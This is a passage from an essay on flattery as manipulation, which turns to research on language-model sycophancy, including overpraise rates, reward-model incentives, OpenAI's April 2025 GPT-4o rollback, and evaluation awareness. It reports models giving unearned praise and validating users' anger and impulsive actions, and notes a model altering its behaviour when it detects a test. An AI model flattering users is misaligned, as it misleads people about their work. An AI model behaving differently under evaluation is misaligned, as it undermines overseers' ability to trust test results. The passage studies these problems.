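In version B, Lee has no false belief to make him feel indebted, but the awkwardness still depends on Dana's pretence. If she had openly offered to call his report excellent in return for a free weekend, he could have laughed and said no. Because she presents the praise as an honest compliment, he can't object without arguing that his own report is mediocre, which few people want to do in front of a colleague. So he goes along with the pretence and then finds it hard to turn her down.

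Pressure from flattery seems to need either a false belief or a pretence that both people keep up, but a trick can work without pressure. The man who hears that only he can handle the difficult client may take the client on because he believes it, even if he would have found it easy to refuse. So flattery does not always combine the two. Still, Greenspan's picture of a foot in both categories fits flattery better than nagging, where the pressure does not depend on any pretence. Her point about keeping the terms of an exchange out of open discussion also best explains version B, though Noggle explains version A more simply.

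| Theory | Version A: Lee believes the praise | Version B: Lee sees through it but finds it awkward to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rudinow: deception or playing on a supposed weakness | Manipulative, because Dana deceives Lee | An attempt to manipulate by deception, which fails. The pressure is manipulative only if she aims it at a supposed weakness that he can't resist |
| Greenspan: unfair terms of exchange, often with elements of deception and coercion | Manipulative, because Lee does not know that Dana staged the admiration he is afraid to lose | Manipulative, because Lee knows the terms but cannot discuss them without seeming rude |
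| Noggle: influence that works by a mistake | Manipulative, because Lee has a false belief | Manipulative pressure only if Lee agrees against his own judgement |
| Cohen: a cluster of features that make a person seem like a machine someone is operating | A clear case, because most of the features are present | A less typical case, because Lee can see what Dana is doing |

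## Is sincere praise manipulative when it is given to get something?

In versions C and D of the shift example, Lee's report is excellent and Dana thinks so. In C, she tells him only because she wants someone to take her shift, while in D she would have told him anyway. Lee might feel a little used if he found out why she had spoken up in C, but he would have no reason to in D. If praise could manipulate only by misrepresenting someone's work or the speaker's opinion of it, Dana would be as innocent in C as in D.

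### How much does a true compliment tell Lee?

Eylon and Heyd hold that true flattery passes on no knowledge even when the speaker is a good judge and has a reputation for being one. They give two reasons. The flatterer would have said nothing if she had not wanted something, and she might have given a false compliment if that had been useful. A simple calculation shows that these are very different failings.

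Suppose Lee has no idea whether his report is good, so he puts the chance at 50%. Dana praises 95% of good reports and 90% of poor ones. Given 100 of each, she would praise 95 good reports and 90 poor ones. Only about 51% of those 185 reports are good, so Lee learns almost nothing from her praise. If she praised 80% of good reports and only 20% of poor ones, 80 of the 100 reports she praised would be good, and he could reasonably raise his estimate to 80%.

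So far this supports Eylon and Heyd. If Lee thinks Dana is selective when she praises nearly everything, he will be much more confident than he should be. His report is excellent, so his belief is true, but only by luck.

Now suppose that Dana is selective but comments only when she wants a favour, which happens one week in five. She then praises 16% of good reports and 4% of poor ones, and 80% of the reports she praises are still good. Her motive makes her praise rarer but no less reliable, as long as she is not more likely to want a favour when the reports are poor.

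| How Dana praises | Good reports she praises | Poor reports she praises | Chance a report is good if she praises it | Chance it is good if she says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everything | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Selectively | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Selectively, but only when she wants a favour | 16% | 4% | 80% | 47% |

The last column shows that Lee does lose some information. If Dana always praised reports on merit, her silence would usually mean that she thought a report fell short, but he can learn very little from it if she praises only when she needs something.

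Eylon and Heyd suggest in a note that the rule against paying compliments for an ulterior motive may be part of what complimenting is, and not only a moral principle, because compliments that break the rule do not transmit knowledge. But an ulterior motive prevents a compliment from transmitting knowledge only if it would lead the speaker to praise poor work. Eylon and Heyd could reply that knowledge requires more than a high probability of being right, and that nobody can learn from a speaker who would have said the same thing falsely if it had suited her. That may be right, but the objection is still to her willingness to praise falsely, and someone can want a favour badly without being willing to do that.

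In Version C, Dana could be either kind of speaker. If the report had been bad, an unscrupulous Dana would still have praised it in the same words, while a scrupulous Dana, who never praises work she thinks is poor, would only have asked about the shift.

### What Lee can still be wrong about

With the unscrupulous Dana, Lee is in much the same position as in version A, except that Dana's words happen to be true. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is speaking without regard for whether what one says is true. This describes the unscrupulous Dana's praise well because, although she believes it, her belief played no part in her decision to say it.

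With the scrupulous Dana, Lee is right about his report and that she admires it. He may be wrong only about why she came over to his desk. That may be enough deception for Belohrad, who, as Cohen reports, thinks that manipulation essentially involves deception. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects that view but agrees that misleading people about one's intentions is a kind of deception. He also quotes Moti Gorin's norm against hiding intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's intentions or interests. Dana's wish for a free weekend is relevant to Lee's interests.

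However, she does not hide her motive for long. A minute later she asks him to take the shift, and he can work out the connection. If he does, he loses only the belief that she came over just to praise the report. She still admires the report, and her admiration was probably what mattered most to him.

A mistake about motive can be more serious when the timing is a large part of the message. Suppose a friend who has not phoned for a year calls to say how much she values the friendship, and then asks for a loan. She may mean every word, but the person she called took the call as a sign that she had been thinking of him, when it showed only that she needed money.

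In version D, Lee has no such false belief. If he suspects Dana's motive, he is mistaken, and he discounts a compliment he could have enjoyed. He may still find it as hard to refuse her as in C, because she says the same words just before the same request. If we considered only the pressure on the target, we would have to treat C and D alike. Dana could avoid the problem in D by asking about the shift first and mentioning the report after he answers. If she doesn't think of this, she is at worst a little careless of his comfort, because she isn't using the praise to get him to agree.

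### Four accounts that can condemn true praise

If the scrupulous Dana manipulates Lee in C, she does so without giving him a false belief about his work or her opinion of it. Several philosophers have developed accounts of manipulation that allow for this.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions what he describes as the dominant view, that people manipulate others only by intentionally bypassing or subverting their rational capacities. Klenk illustrates the problem with this view using a politician who learns that voters care about the environment. She does not care about it at all, but she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. The voters have responded sensibly to her arguments, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

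In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, influence tracks reasons if the influencer would not use it without them. The scrupulous Dana's praise tracks the reasons for thinking well of the report, but not Lee's reasons for working on Saturday. She would have praised the report just as warmly if he had been hoping to go to a concert. Since she wants him to work the shift, Gorin can call C manipulative, but only if she deliberately fails to track Lee's reasons, and she may never have thought about them.

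Klenk's account does not require her to have done so. He defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator uses a method to get someone to do something, and disregards whether it will reveal to that person any reasons he has for doing it. She need not be aware of this disregard. Dana praises Lee's report because people tend to say yes after a compliment, and she would have praised it even if that revealed no reason for him to take the shift. So on Klenk's account C is manipulative, whether or not she is scrupulous. D is not, because there she is not using the praise to get rid of her shift.

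Klenk's condition concerns the method of influence, so caring about Lee's interests does not exempt Dana from it. She might have checked that his weekend was free and thought the extra pay would be useful to him. If she then praised his report instead of telling him about the pay, she would still be influencing him carelessly in Klenk's sense.

Klenk's definition need not cover every smile and pleasant remark that comes before a request, because he thinks that pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons as well as arguments can. If Dana looks exhausted when she asks, Lee can see why she needs a weekend off. But Klenk accepts that the definition is broad, and that parents, lovers and bantering friends often manipulate each other in his sense. He does not think manipulation is always wrong, so his verdict on C leaves open whether Dana has done anything she should regret.

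Massimo Renzo focuses on the target's reasons for acting. In the passages the encyclopedia entry quotes, he says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to his reasons, wanting him either to fail to do what he has reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. This helps with a case that is awkward for other accounts. Suppose it is Lee's turn to work a weekend, and Dana praises his report because she doubts he will be fair about the weekend. If Lee says yes because he is pleased with himself, he has done the right thing for the wrong reason, and Renzo can say that Dana manipulated him.

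Renzo's verdict on C itself depends on Lee's reason for agreeing and the reason Dana intends him to have. If Lee agrees because pride has made him forget his weekend plans, and Dana was counting on that, she has manipulated him. If he agrees because he likes to help colleagues who respect his work, it is hard to see what is wrong with his reason, since Dana really does respect his work in C, whereas she was only pretending to in version A.

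Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, judges character rather than single acts, so her verdict on C depends on Dana's habits. If Dana has praised Lee four times this year, each time just before asking for something, it is reasonable to call her manipulative even though every compliment was true. According to the encyclopedia entry, Baron later argued that a person can manipulate by intending to get her way and being reckless about how she does it, even if she is unaware of that intention. Dana may therefore be mistaken when she sincerely says that she was only being nice.

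Doing too little to influence others is also a vice. A colleague so afraid of influencing others that she never praised anyone who might be useful to her would be too scrupulous. In C, if Dana would have said nothing about an excellent report unless she needed something, then in most weeks she says nothing about Lee's good work. Her silence in those weeks may be a worse failing than her compliment this week, and she could correct it by praising him more often.

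### Encouragement, thanks and courtship

If praise with a purpose were always manipulative, teachers would often be manipulating their pupils, because they praise them to make them work. Yet few people object to this. A good teacher's praise can be defended because it fits her purpose. She tells a pupil that his opening paragraph is clear because she wants him to write more clear paragraphs, and knowing what he did well helps him to do so. It is no defence that people normally flatter only their superiors, because a person can manipulate someone below her as easily as someone above her.

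Sincere praise in the classroom can still do harm. In a 2002 review of research on praise and children's motivation, the psychologists Jennifer Henderlong and Mark Lepper concluded that praise children see as sincere is especially motivating when it promotes their autonomy and makes them feel competent. Praise that feels controlling can reduce their motivation. A boy who is told that his handwriting is lovely and that he should now copy out another page may believe the compliment and still lose interest in handwriting. Such findings show that people can object to being steered by praise even when they believe it, although the research concerns motivation rather than manipulation.

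People also thank each other before making a request. If Dana thanks Lee for covering a shift in March and then asks him to cover another, she probably hopes that the thanks will help. But thanking him also acknowledges that she owes him and reminds him that he has already done his share. This gives him a reason to refuse as well as a pleasant feeling that may incline him to agree, whereas praise for a report gives him only the pleasant feeling.

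Courtship is a harder case, because a suitor who praises someone hopes to win a great deal. Eylon and Heyd deny that he is flattering her, because he believes what he says, at least figuratively, and seeks love between equals rather than personal gain. Sarah Buss, whose argument the encyclopedia entry summarises, holds that cultivating romantic love often involves manipulation, much of it benign. They agree that an ordinary suitor does nothing wrong, and disagree only about what to call his behaviour. Either way, his praise is connected to his request in a way that Dana's is not. He wants to be with her because of the qualities he admires, whereas the quality of Lee's report is not why Dana wants him to work on Saturday.

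Motives are usually more mixed than those in C and D. Dana may be glad to tell Lee what she thinks, and also glad that it will put him in a good mood. She might have told him anyway, but next week rather than today. Or she might have already planned to praise the report this morning, then decided to ask about the shift right afterwards because she knew it would be a good moment. In that case she would be using the timing of her request, not the praise, to influence him.

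People are also poor judges of their own motives. The encyclopedia entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks give her too little attention. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Similarly, a person may believe that she would have given a compliment even if she had wanted nothing, when she would have forgotten to. Dana could check by asking herself how often she has praised Lee's work when she wanted nothing.

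### Three tests for instrumental praise

Three questions can help sort these cases. Would the speaker have given the praise if it were false? Is the praise relevant to the request? Would it still work if she disclosed its purpose?

The calculation with reports shows why it matters whether Dana would have given the praise if it were false. If she would have, Lee's evidence is nearly worthless, even when the praise is true. The unscrupulous Dana fails this test in C, while the scrupulous Dana passes. Tactful people fail it too. Someone who calls dinner delicious, and would have done so whatever she had eaten, is merely being polite. So failing the test does not prove manipulation, and someone who passes it may still be manipulative in the way Klenk and Renzo describe.

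Unlike the scrupulous Dana's praise, the teacher's praise bears on the request. If Dana asked Lee to check her own report because his was so good, the compliment would give him a reason to think he was the right person to ask. It gives him no reason to think he is the right person to work on Saturday. But the praise is equally irrelevant to the shift in C and D, so irrelevance matters only when the speaker is using the praise to get a yes. Relevant praise can also be dishonest. The man who is told that only he can handle the difficult client hears praise that bears directly on the request but is false.

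Disclosure is the most revealing of the three tests. A teacher can tell her pupils that she praises what they do well so that they will do it again, and her praise will work as well as before. The suitor's purpose is already known. The unscrupulous Dana, however, would have to tell Lee that the report was excellent but that she would have said so whatever it was like, because she wanted her weekend free, and this would make her compliment worthless to Lee.

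The scrupulous Dana could tell Lee that the report was excellent and that she was mentioning it today because she needed a favour. Plenty of people say things like this. Lee might still be pleased, since the compliment is true, and he might still take the shift. But her frankness would also make it easier for him to refuse, because he could thank her and joke that the compliment wasn't quite enough. If she would be happy to admit her motive and expects he wouldn't mind hearing it, her praise is no worse than ordinary charm. If she keeps quiet because she needs him to think the compliment has nothing to do with the shift, she is relying on his mistake.

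Some influence is manipulative even though it would still work if the manipulator disclosed it. Klenk takes an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his grown-up daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He wants her to feel guilty, she does, and she cancels the trip. He could admit what he was doing without making her feel any less guilty.

Other kinds of influence seem harmless even though they would fail if disclosed. Greenspan mentions getting a boss to do something that he would not consider if he saw it as someone else's idea. She also raises the suggestion that manipulation is justified only when its target would endorse the process. This is more lenient than requiring disclosure beforehand, because people often don't mind learning later how someone managed them. Lee, for example, might well laugh if Dana confessed on Monday that she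 had been saving up the compliment.

Together, the tests support different verdicts on the two Danas in version C. The unscrupulous one manipulates Lee for much the same reason as in version A, and she deserves no credit for his report being excellent. The scrupulous one manipulates him mildly if she relies on him believing her praise was spontaneous or feeling awkward about refusing. If she relies on neither, she is only being charming at a convenient moment. In version D, Dana does not manipulate him, although the effect on him may be the same.

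### How wrong is it?

Aquinas followed Augustine in usually counting flattery as a slight sin. Eylon and Heyd explain that he did so because of what flatterers typically aim at. Someone who flatters only because he craves to please people, or wants to avoid some evil or get something he needs, does not act against charity. But Aquinas thought flattery could be a mortal sin if it encouraged someone to sin, if the flatterer meant to injure the person in body or soul, or if it gave an occasion for sin, even unintentionally. By this standard, Dana's offence in C is slight at most, since she wants a weekend off and means Lee no harm.

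Aquinas also judged quarrelling a more grievous sin than flattery, but flattery the more vile, because the flatterer deceives people and works in secret. He observed that people are more ashamed of vile sins than of grievous ones, which may explain why someone would be embarrassed to admit to a harmless but calculated compliment. Eylon and Heyd think he was too lenient on flattery. They argue that people quarrel as equals, and friends can quarrel and stay friends, whereas flattery replaces friendship with a fake. But their objection applies much better to versions A and B than to the scrupulous Dana, who could be a real friend to Lee and also want a weekend off.

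Flattery can also wrong people other than its target. Eylon and Heyd point out that if an employee wins a promotion by praising his manager, the result may be unfair to others, whether or not the manager enjoyed the praise. They add that observers are less indignant when the flatterer deserved the benefit or the inequality was unjust to begin with. In Lee's office, the scrupulous Dana may treat her other colleagues unfairly if her compliments get her out of ever working a weekend.

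According to the encyclopedia entry, Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. It is difficult to name a right of Lee's that the scrupulous Dana infringes, because she told him the truth about his report and he was free to refuse. On Gibert's view, Dana may have manipulated Lee without wronging him. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, reach a compatible conclusion. They reason that if no feature is common to all cases of manipulation, there need not be a single moral reason against all of them. They suggest that sulking to get one's way is always bad but comforting a friend is fine, although both are arguably manipulative.

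Cohen defends manipulation more positively. He argues that none of the features that can make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate, overcome psychological barriers and understand each other when rational persuasion would not work. According to the encyclopedia entry, one of his examples is using non-rational influence to calm a person's insecurities and so make a social encounter easier. Praise is well suited to this. A host who admires a nervous guest's coat may only want him to relax.

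This is a good defence of the host but only a partial defence of Dana. Her compliment may well make the conversation easier, since asking for favours is unpleasant and people like some friendly talk first. But she also gains a free weekend, and Lee gives one up. Easing the conversation does not justify getting him to do something he would otherwise have had good reason to refuse. (Even according to the publisher's description of Cohen's book, manipulation is often morally bad.) How much this matters depends mostly on what the weekend was worth to him. She has done him very little harm if he had no plans, but the same true compliment looks much worse if he misses his daughter's birthday, especially if Dana knew about it.

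Praise also becomes harder to trust if people often behave as Dana does in C. Eylon and Heyd note that people with power and status, who are often flattered, sometimes become too suspicious to take any compliment at face value. The same could happen on a small scale in an office where colleagues praised each other only before asking for something. Even if all the praise were true, Lee would learn to wonder what Dana wanted whenever she praised his work. He would then enjoy her praise less even when she wanted nothing.

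## How much unearned praise do language models give, and why?

If Lee shows his report to a chatbot instead of a colleague, he doesn't have to wonder whether the chatbot wants a free weekend, but he may still hear that a mediocre report is excellent. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Most studies of their sycophancy, or tendency to please users, have measured agreement with users, and few have measured praise.

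### Praise, agreement and validation

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) collected complaints that people posted on Reddit in the second half of 2025. One user had asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT replied that the user's feelings were justified, that the colleague had been somewhat disrespectful, and that the user had shown amazing bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided there had been no real conflict.

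*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses "praise" to mean a positive evaluation of the user, the user's approach or the user's work. In that sense, only the remark about bravery is praise. Accepting the user's feelings is validation, and taking the user's side about the colleague is agreement. A model can take Lee's side without complimenting him, or praise him without agreeing, for example by telling him that his argument is brilliant but his conclusion is wrong.

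If one internal process produced both praise and agreement, training a model to contradict its users' mistakes would also make it less flattering, but if the two are separate, a developer could fix one without changing the other.

### Separate directions inside the model

Several of the same researchers had already tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). They wrote simple sums and factual questions in which the user suggests an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They kept only the questions that the model got right without a suggestion, so that it could not be agreeing out of ignorance. They then independently varied whether the user's answer was correct and whether the reply contained praise such as "You are fantastic".

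Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over replies with praise, did the same for replies without it, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible lists that marks praise. They used the same method to find one direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones.

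In the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both in every layer.

Two behaviours could have different directions and still depend on each other, so the researchers also added one direction at a time to the model's internal numbers while it was answering, and counted how often each behaviour occurred. On average across layers, adding the praise direction to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points and changed neither kind of agreement by more than about 0.4 points. Adding the direction for false agreement changed false agreement by 16.6 points and the other behaviours by about 1 point at most. The effects were less separate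 in the smaller LLaMA 8B, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points but also changed agreement by up to 7.9 points.

Earlier researchers had increased and reduced "sycophancy" as if it were a single behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction averaged over several behaviours overlaps with each one, so it can shift them all together even though they are separable.

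This is good evidence that a model can become less agreeable without becoming less flattering. It is weaker evidence about unearned praise, because the researchers inserted the praise themselves and did not distinguish earned from unearned praise. They showed that the model's later layers distinguish agreeing with a falsehood from confirming a truth, but they did not look for a similar difference between flattering a bad report and praising a good one.

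### Measuring praise against what the user deserves

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Warm congratulations on adding 5 and 5 suit a small child but would sound odd to a mathematics professor. *Sycophantic Praise* therefore uses a measure, SyPr, that compares the praise in a reply with the praise the situation warrants.

The researchers measure observed praise from the reply alone. Another language model, GPT-5.4, labels each sentence as praise of the person, the process or the outcome, or as no praise. It also rates the intensity of any praise, which the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. "That's correct" counts as very mild praise. The total for each kind of praise is the sum of its intensities.

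Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution minus the user's expected ability, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

warranted praise = scale × logistic(intercept + slope × (quality − expected ability))

The logistic function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises as people do better than expected but stays within the scale. The excess is observed praise minus warranted praise, or zero if observed praise is smaller. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three kinds of praise.

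The numbers in this example are invented. Lee's report has a quality of 0.3, and someone with his experience should manage 0.7. With a scale of 2, an intercept of −1 and a slope of 3, the sum inside the brackets is −1 + 3 × (−0.4) = −2.2. The logistic function turns this into about 0.10, and doubling that gives warranted praise of about 0.20. If a chatbot's reply contains 0.80 of praise, the excess is 0.60. If a trainee with an expected ability of 0.1 had written the same report, warranted praise would be about 0.80, and the same reply would contain no excess.

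Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real values from their own judgements of replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They got a scale of 3.22, an intercept of −1.34 and a slope of 4.23. With these values, Lee's report would warrant about 0.15.

The formula doesn't penalize too little praise, so a model that never praised anyone would get a perfect score. It also adds up praise from sentence to sentence, so a long reply with several mild compliments can score as badly as a short one with a single extravagant compliment.

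### How often models overpraise

The researchers built 13,200 test cases from imaginary users and prepared messages. The users ranged from five-year-olds to professors. Some of their messages answered questions in school mathematics, chemistry or economics, and others gave a moral argument. The rest offered an empty statement, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which the user claimed to find profound. Half of the messages ended with the question "What do you think?"

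| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, without the question | Excessive, with "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

One of the figures for GPT-5.4 is probably wrong. Half the messages included the question, so the overall rate should be midway between the last two columns, as it is for the other three models. For GPT-5.4 the midpoint is about 11 percent, but the overall rate is listed as 15. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.4 or Claude overpraised less, but both clearly overpraised less than Qwen and DeepSeek.

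Overpraise varied more by subject than by model. Claude overpraised in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning but 0.3 percent of replies about chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9 percent of replies and DeepSeek in 67.7 percent. In one example, a therapist defended being a physician on the grounds that "being there seems better than walking away". Claude called this a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not come up with naturally.

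Part of this gap could come from the formula. A correct answer in chemistry has a quality of 1, which is never below expectation, so even a chemistry professor who gets an easy question right is entitled to about 0.67 of each kind of praise. A moral argument gets a mark between 0 and 1, which is often below expectation. But two of the researchers also judged 1,000 replies themselves, without the formula, and still found a large gap.

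| Subject | GPT-5.4: replies the researchers judged excessive | Claude Sonnet 4.6: replies the researchers judged excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| "Profound" statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |
| School mathematics | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's gap between moral reasoning and chemistry is smaller here than it is according to SyPr, and its replies about school mathematics look noticeably worse than GPT-5.4's. The general pattern probably arises because a wrong answer in chemistry is plainly wrong, while a generous reader could find something thoughtful in almost any moral argument. All four models most often praised insight (depth, nuance or originality), and this praise was also the most likely to be excessive. Praise for completing a task successfully was much more often deserved.

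Lee would be more likely to get an inflated opinion of his report if he asked "What do you think?" than if he pasted it in without comment. This is unfortunate, because people who ask that question often want to know the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question may lead the model to treat the user as someone who wants reassurance. Another possible explanation is that a model has less reason to evaluate a message that doesn't contain a question. That could explain why GPT-5.4 and Qwen gave more praise of every sort when asked, but not why Claude overpraised more even though it praised slightly less often.

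### Praise that barely changes

The researchers also sorted the test cases into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose nearly 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12. The praise it gave rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. The other models were similar. DeepSeek, which gave the most praise, went from 1.29 to 3.06. These totals combine the three kinds of praise.

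The top of that range is somewhat doubtful, because the people who judged the replies said only whether praise was excessive, never whether there was too little. For a good contribution, any sufficiently high level of warranted praise would have fitted their judgements equally well, so the figure of 8.12 does not mean that anyone thought GPT-5.4 should have been four times as enthusiastic. The bottom of the range is more informative. Contributions that deserved almost no praise still received a fair amount, and in the groups just above them the models had little room to be more positive about better work. A user learns very little from such praise, as with the version of Dana who praises nearly every report.

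The models also did not adjust their praise much to the person. On the factual subjects, Claude praised users with the lowest expected ability 67.7 percent of the time and those with the highest about 51 percent. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 55 and 60 percent at every ability level. On moral arguments and supposedly profound statements, the models praised professors about as much as they praised children.

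### How reliable are the judgements?

These rates depend on someone's opinion of how much praise is too much. The two researchers who judged the 1,000 replies agreed well, with a kappa of 0.742, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had designed the measure and may have shared its assumptions, so the team also asked two American schoolteachers to judge replies. Each had more than 30 years in the classroom, had not seen SyPr, and received only a definition of praise. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.581, and their average agreement with the researchers was 0.454. So people outside the team can recognise excessive praise, but they often disagree with the researchers about how much is too much.

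SyPr matches people's judgements better than simpler methods. When given one reply that the researchers had called excessive and one that they had not, it scored the excessive reply higher about 92 percent of the time. A GPT-5.4 judge that read the whole conversation and rated the praise directly did so 70 percent of the time, and adding up the praise without considering what the user deserved did so 85 percent of the time. Against the teachers' judgements, SyPr was right 84 percent of the time, the GPT-5.4 judge 70 percent and the praise total 76 percent. So most of what people object to is the amount of praise, and accounting for the user's ability and the quality of the work adds a smaller but useful improvement.

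Expected ability is probably the weakest part. GPT-5.4 estimated it from a description of each user or from a short conversation, and the two methods could give very different estimates. On economics questions, it gave a mathematics professor an expected score of 72 percent from the description and 22 percent from the conversation. For judging profound statements, the researchers had put a five-year-old's ability at 0.10, but GPT-5.4 put it at 0.55. Such differences change how much praise a user deserves even when the user wrote exactly the same thing.

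The tests also used short exchanges with invented people. In a 2026 study, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The rate rose to 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. The classifier checked whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of people's ideas, but also whether Claude pushed back and kept to its positions, so the 9 percent figure doesn't measure unearned praise alone. Still, as in SyPr, sycophancy was most common where there is no answer to check.

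### What human ratings reward

Developers usually base the last stage of a language model's training on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. If the raters have even a slight preference for flattering replies, the reward model can learn to give flattery higher scores, and the language model will then learn to flatter more.

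Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreeable replies in 2024, in a large set of ratings from Anthropic. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that collecting more ratings cannot solve the problem. Raters record which of two replies they prefer, but not whether they chose it because it was better or because it was more agreeable, so the reward model cannot learn the difference.

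That argument shows how training could cause sycophancy, but not how much it does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the evidence as observational and notes that it does not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the method that trains against it. Sharma's raters preferred replies that agreed with the user, but if agreement and praise are as separate as the steering experiments suggest, the raters did not necessarily prefer praise as well.

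Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to testing praise. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question they prepared two replies with much the same content, one more sycophantic than the other, and asked three people which was better. The sycophantic reply in their example mixes agreement with praise, telling the user that he is absolutely right to ask and that his question is insightful.

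People chose the sycophantic reply only about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Developers often use language models in place of human raters because they are cheaper, so flattery can enter training this way even if people do not especially want it. The study's four reward models, which were trained on human choices, chose the sycophantic reply about as often as people did, or slightly less, though often for different questions. These results do not fit the simple explanation that people reward flattery and reward models exaggerate that preference.

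But the people in this study were reading replies to somebody else's question. In Vonk's terms they were observers, who judge a flatterer more harshly than the target does. A user who rates a reply to his own question is the target, and may well be more generous to a model that has just called him insightful. If so, ratings from a model's own users are the most likely to teach it to flatter.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

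OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added such ratings to its training in the spring of 2025. It released an update to its model GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

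In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up and penalised it for those marked with a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably made the shift larger because they can favour agreeable replies. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

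OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the company's own expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, even though its written rules for its models already discouraged it. It released the update based on the users' reactions. Asking a few users whether they like a model will not reveal that it pleases people too much.

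OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its own testers. But the explanation is an early assessment by the people responsible. OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see whether the flattery went away. The episode therefore supports the idea that users' approval can teach a model to flatter, but it does not show how much of the everyday overpraise in later models has the same cause.

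### Newer models

Developers have since tried to reduce sycophancy, and their own tests show some success. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing the model and its test results, Anthropic says sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, the Claude model tested with SyPr. Anthropic also says that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, have become slightly more common. SyPr would not detect this increase, because it counts a reply as perfect even if it withholds deserved praise.

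Unearned praise is also hard to measure because newer models are better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how such awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If a model praised bad work less when it detected a test, its developer would see less unearned praise than a user like Lee, who wants to know whether his report is good.

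## Does a language model's praise mislead users, press them, or both?

Suppose a chatbot tells Lee that his mediocre report is excellent. He may believe it, as he believed Dana in version A, or he may doubt it but enjoy the conversation enough to come back. Version B is harder to reproduce, because a chatbot commenting on a report usually hasn't asked Lee for anything he could feel awkward refusing.

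Few experiments test these possibilities with praise itself. Most experimenters have instead varied the model's agreement with the user's opinions or its validation of the user's conduct, so most of the evidence about praise is indirect.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

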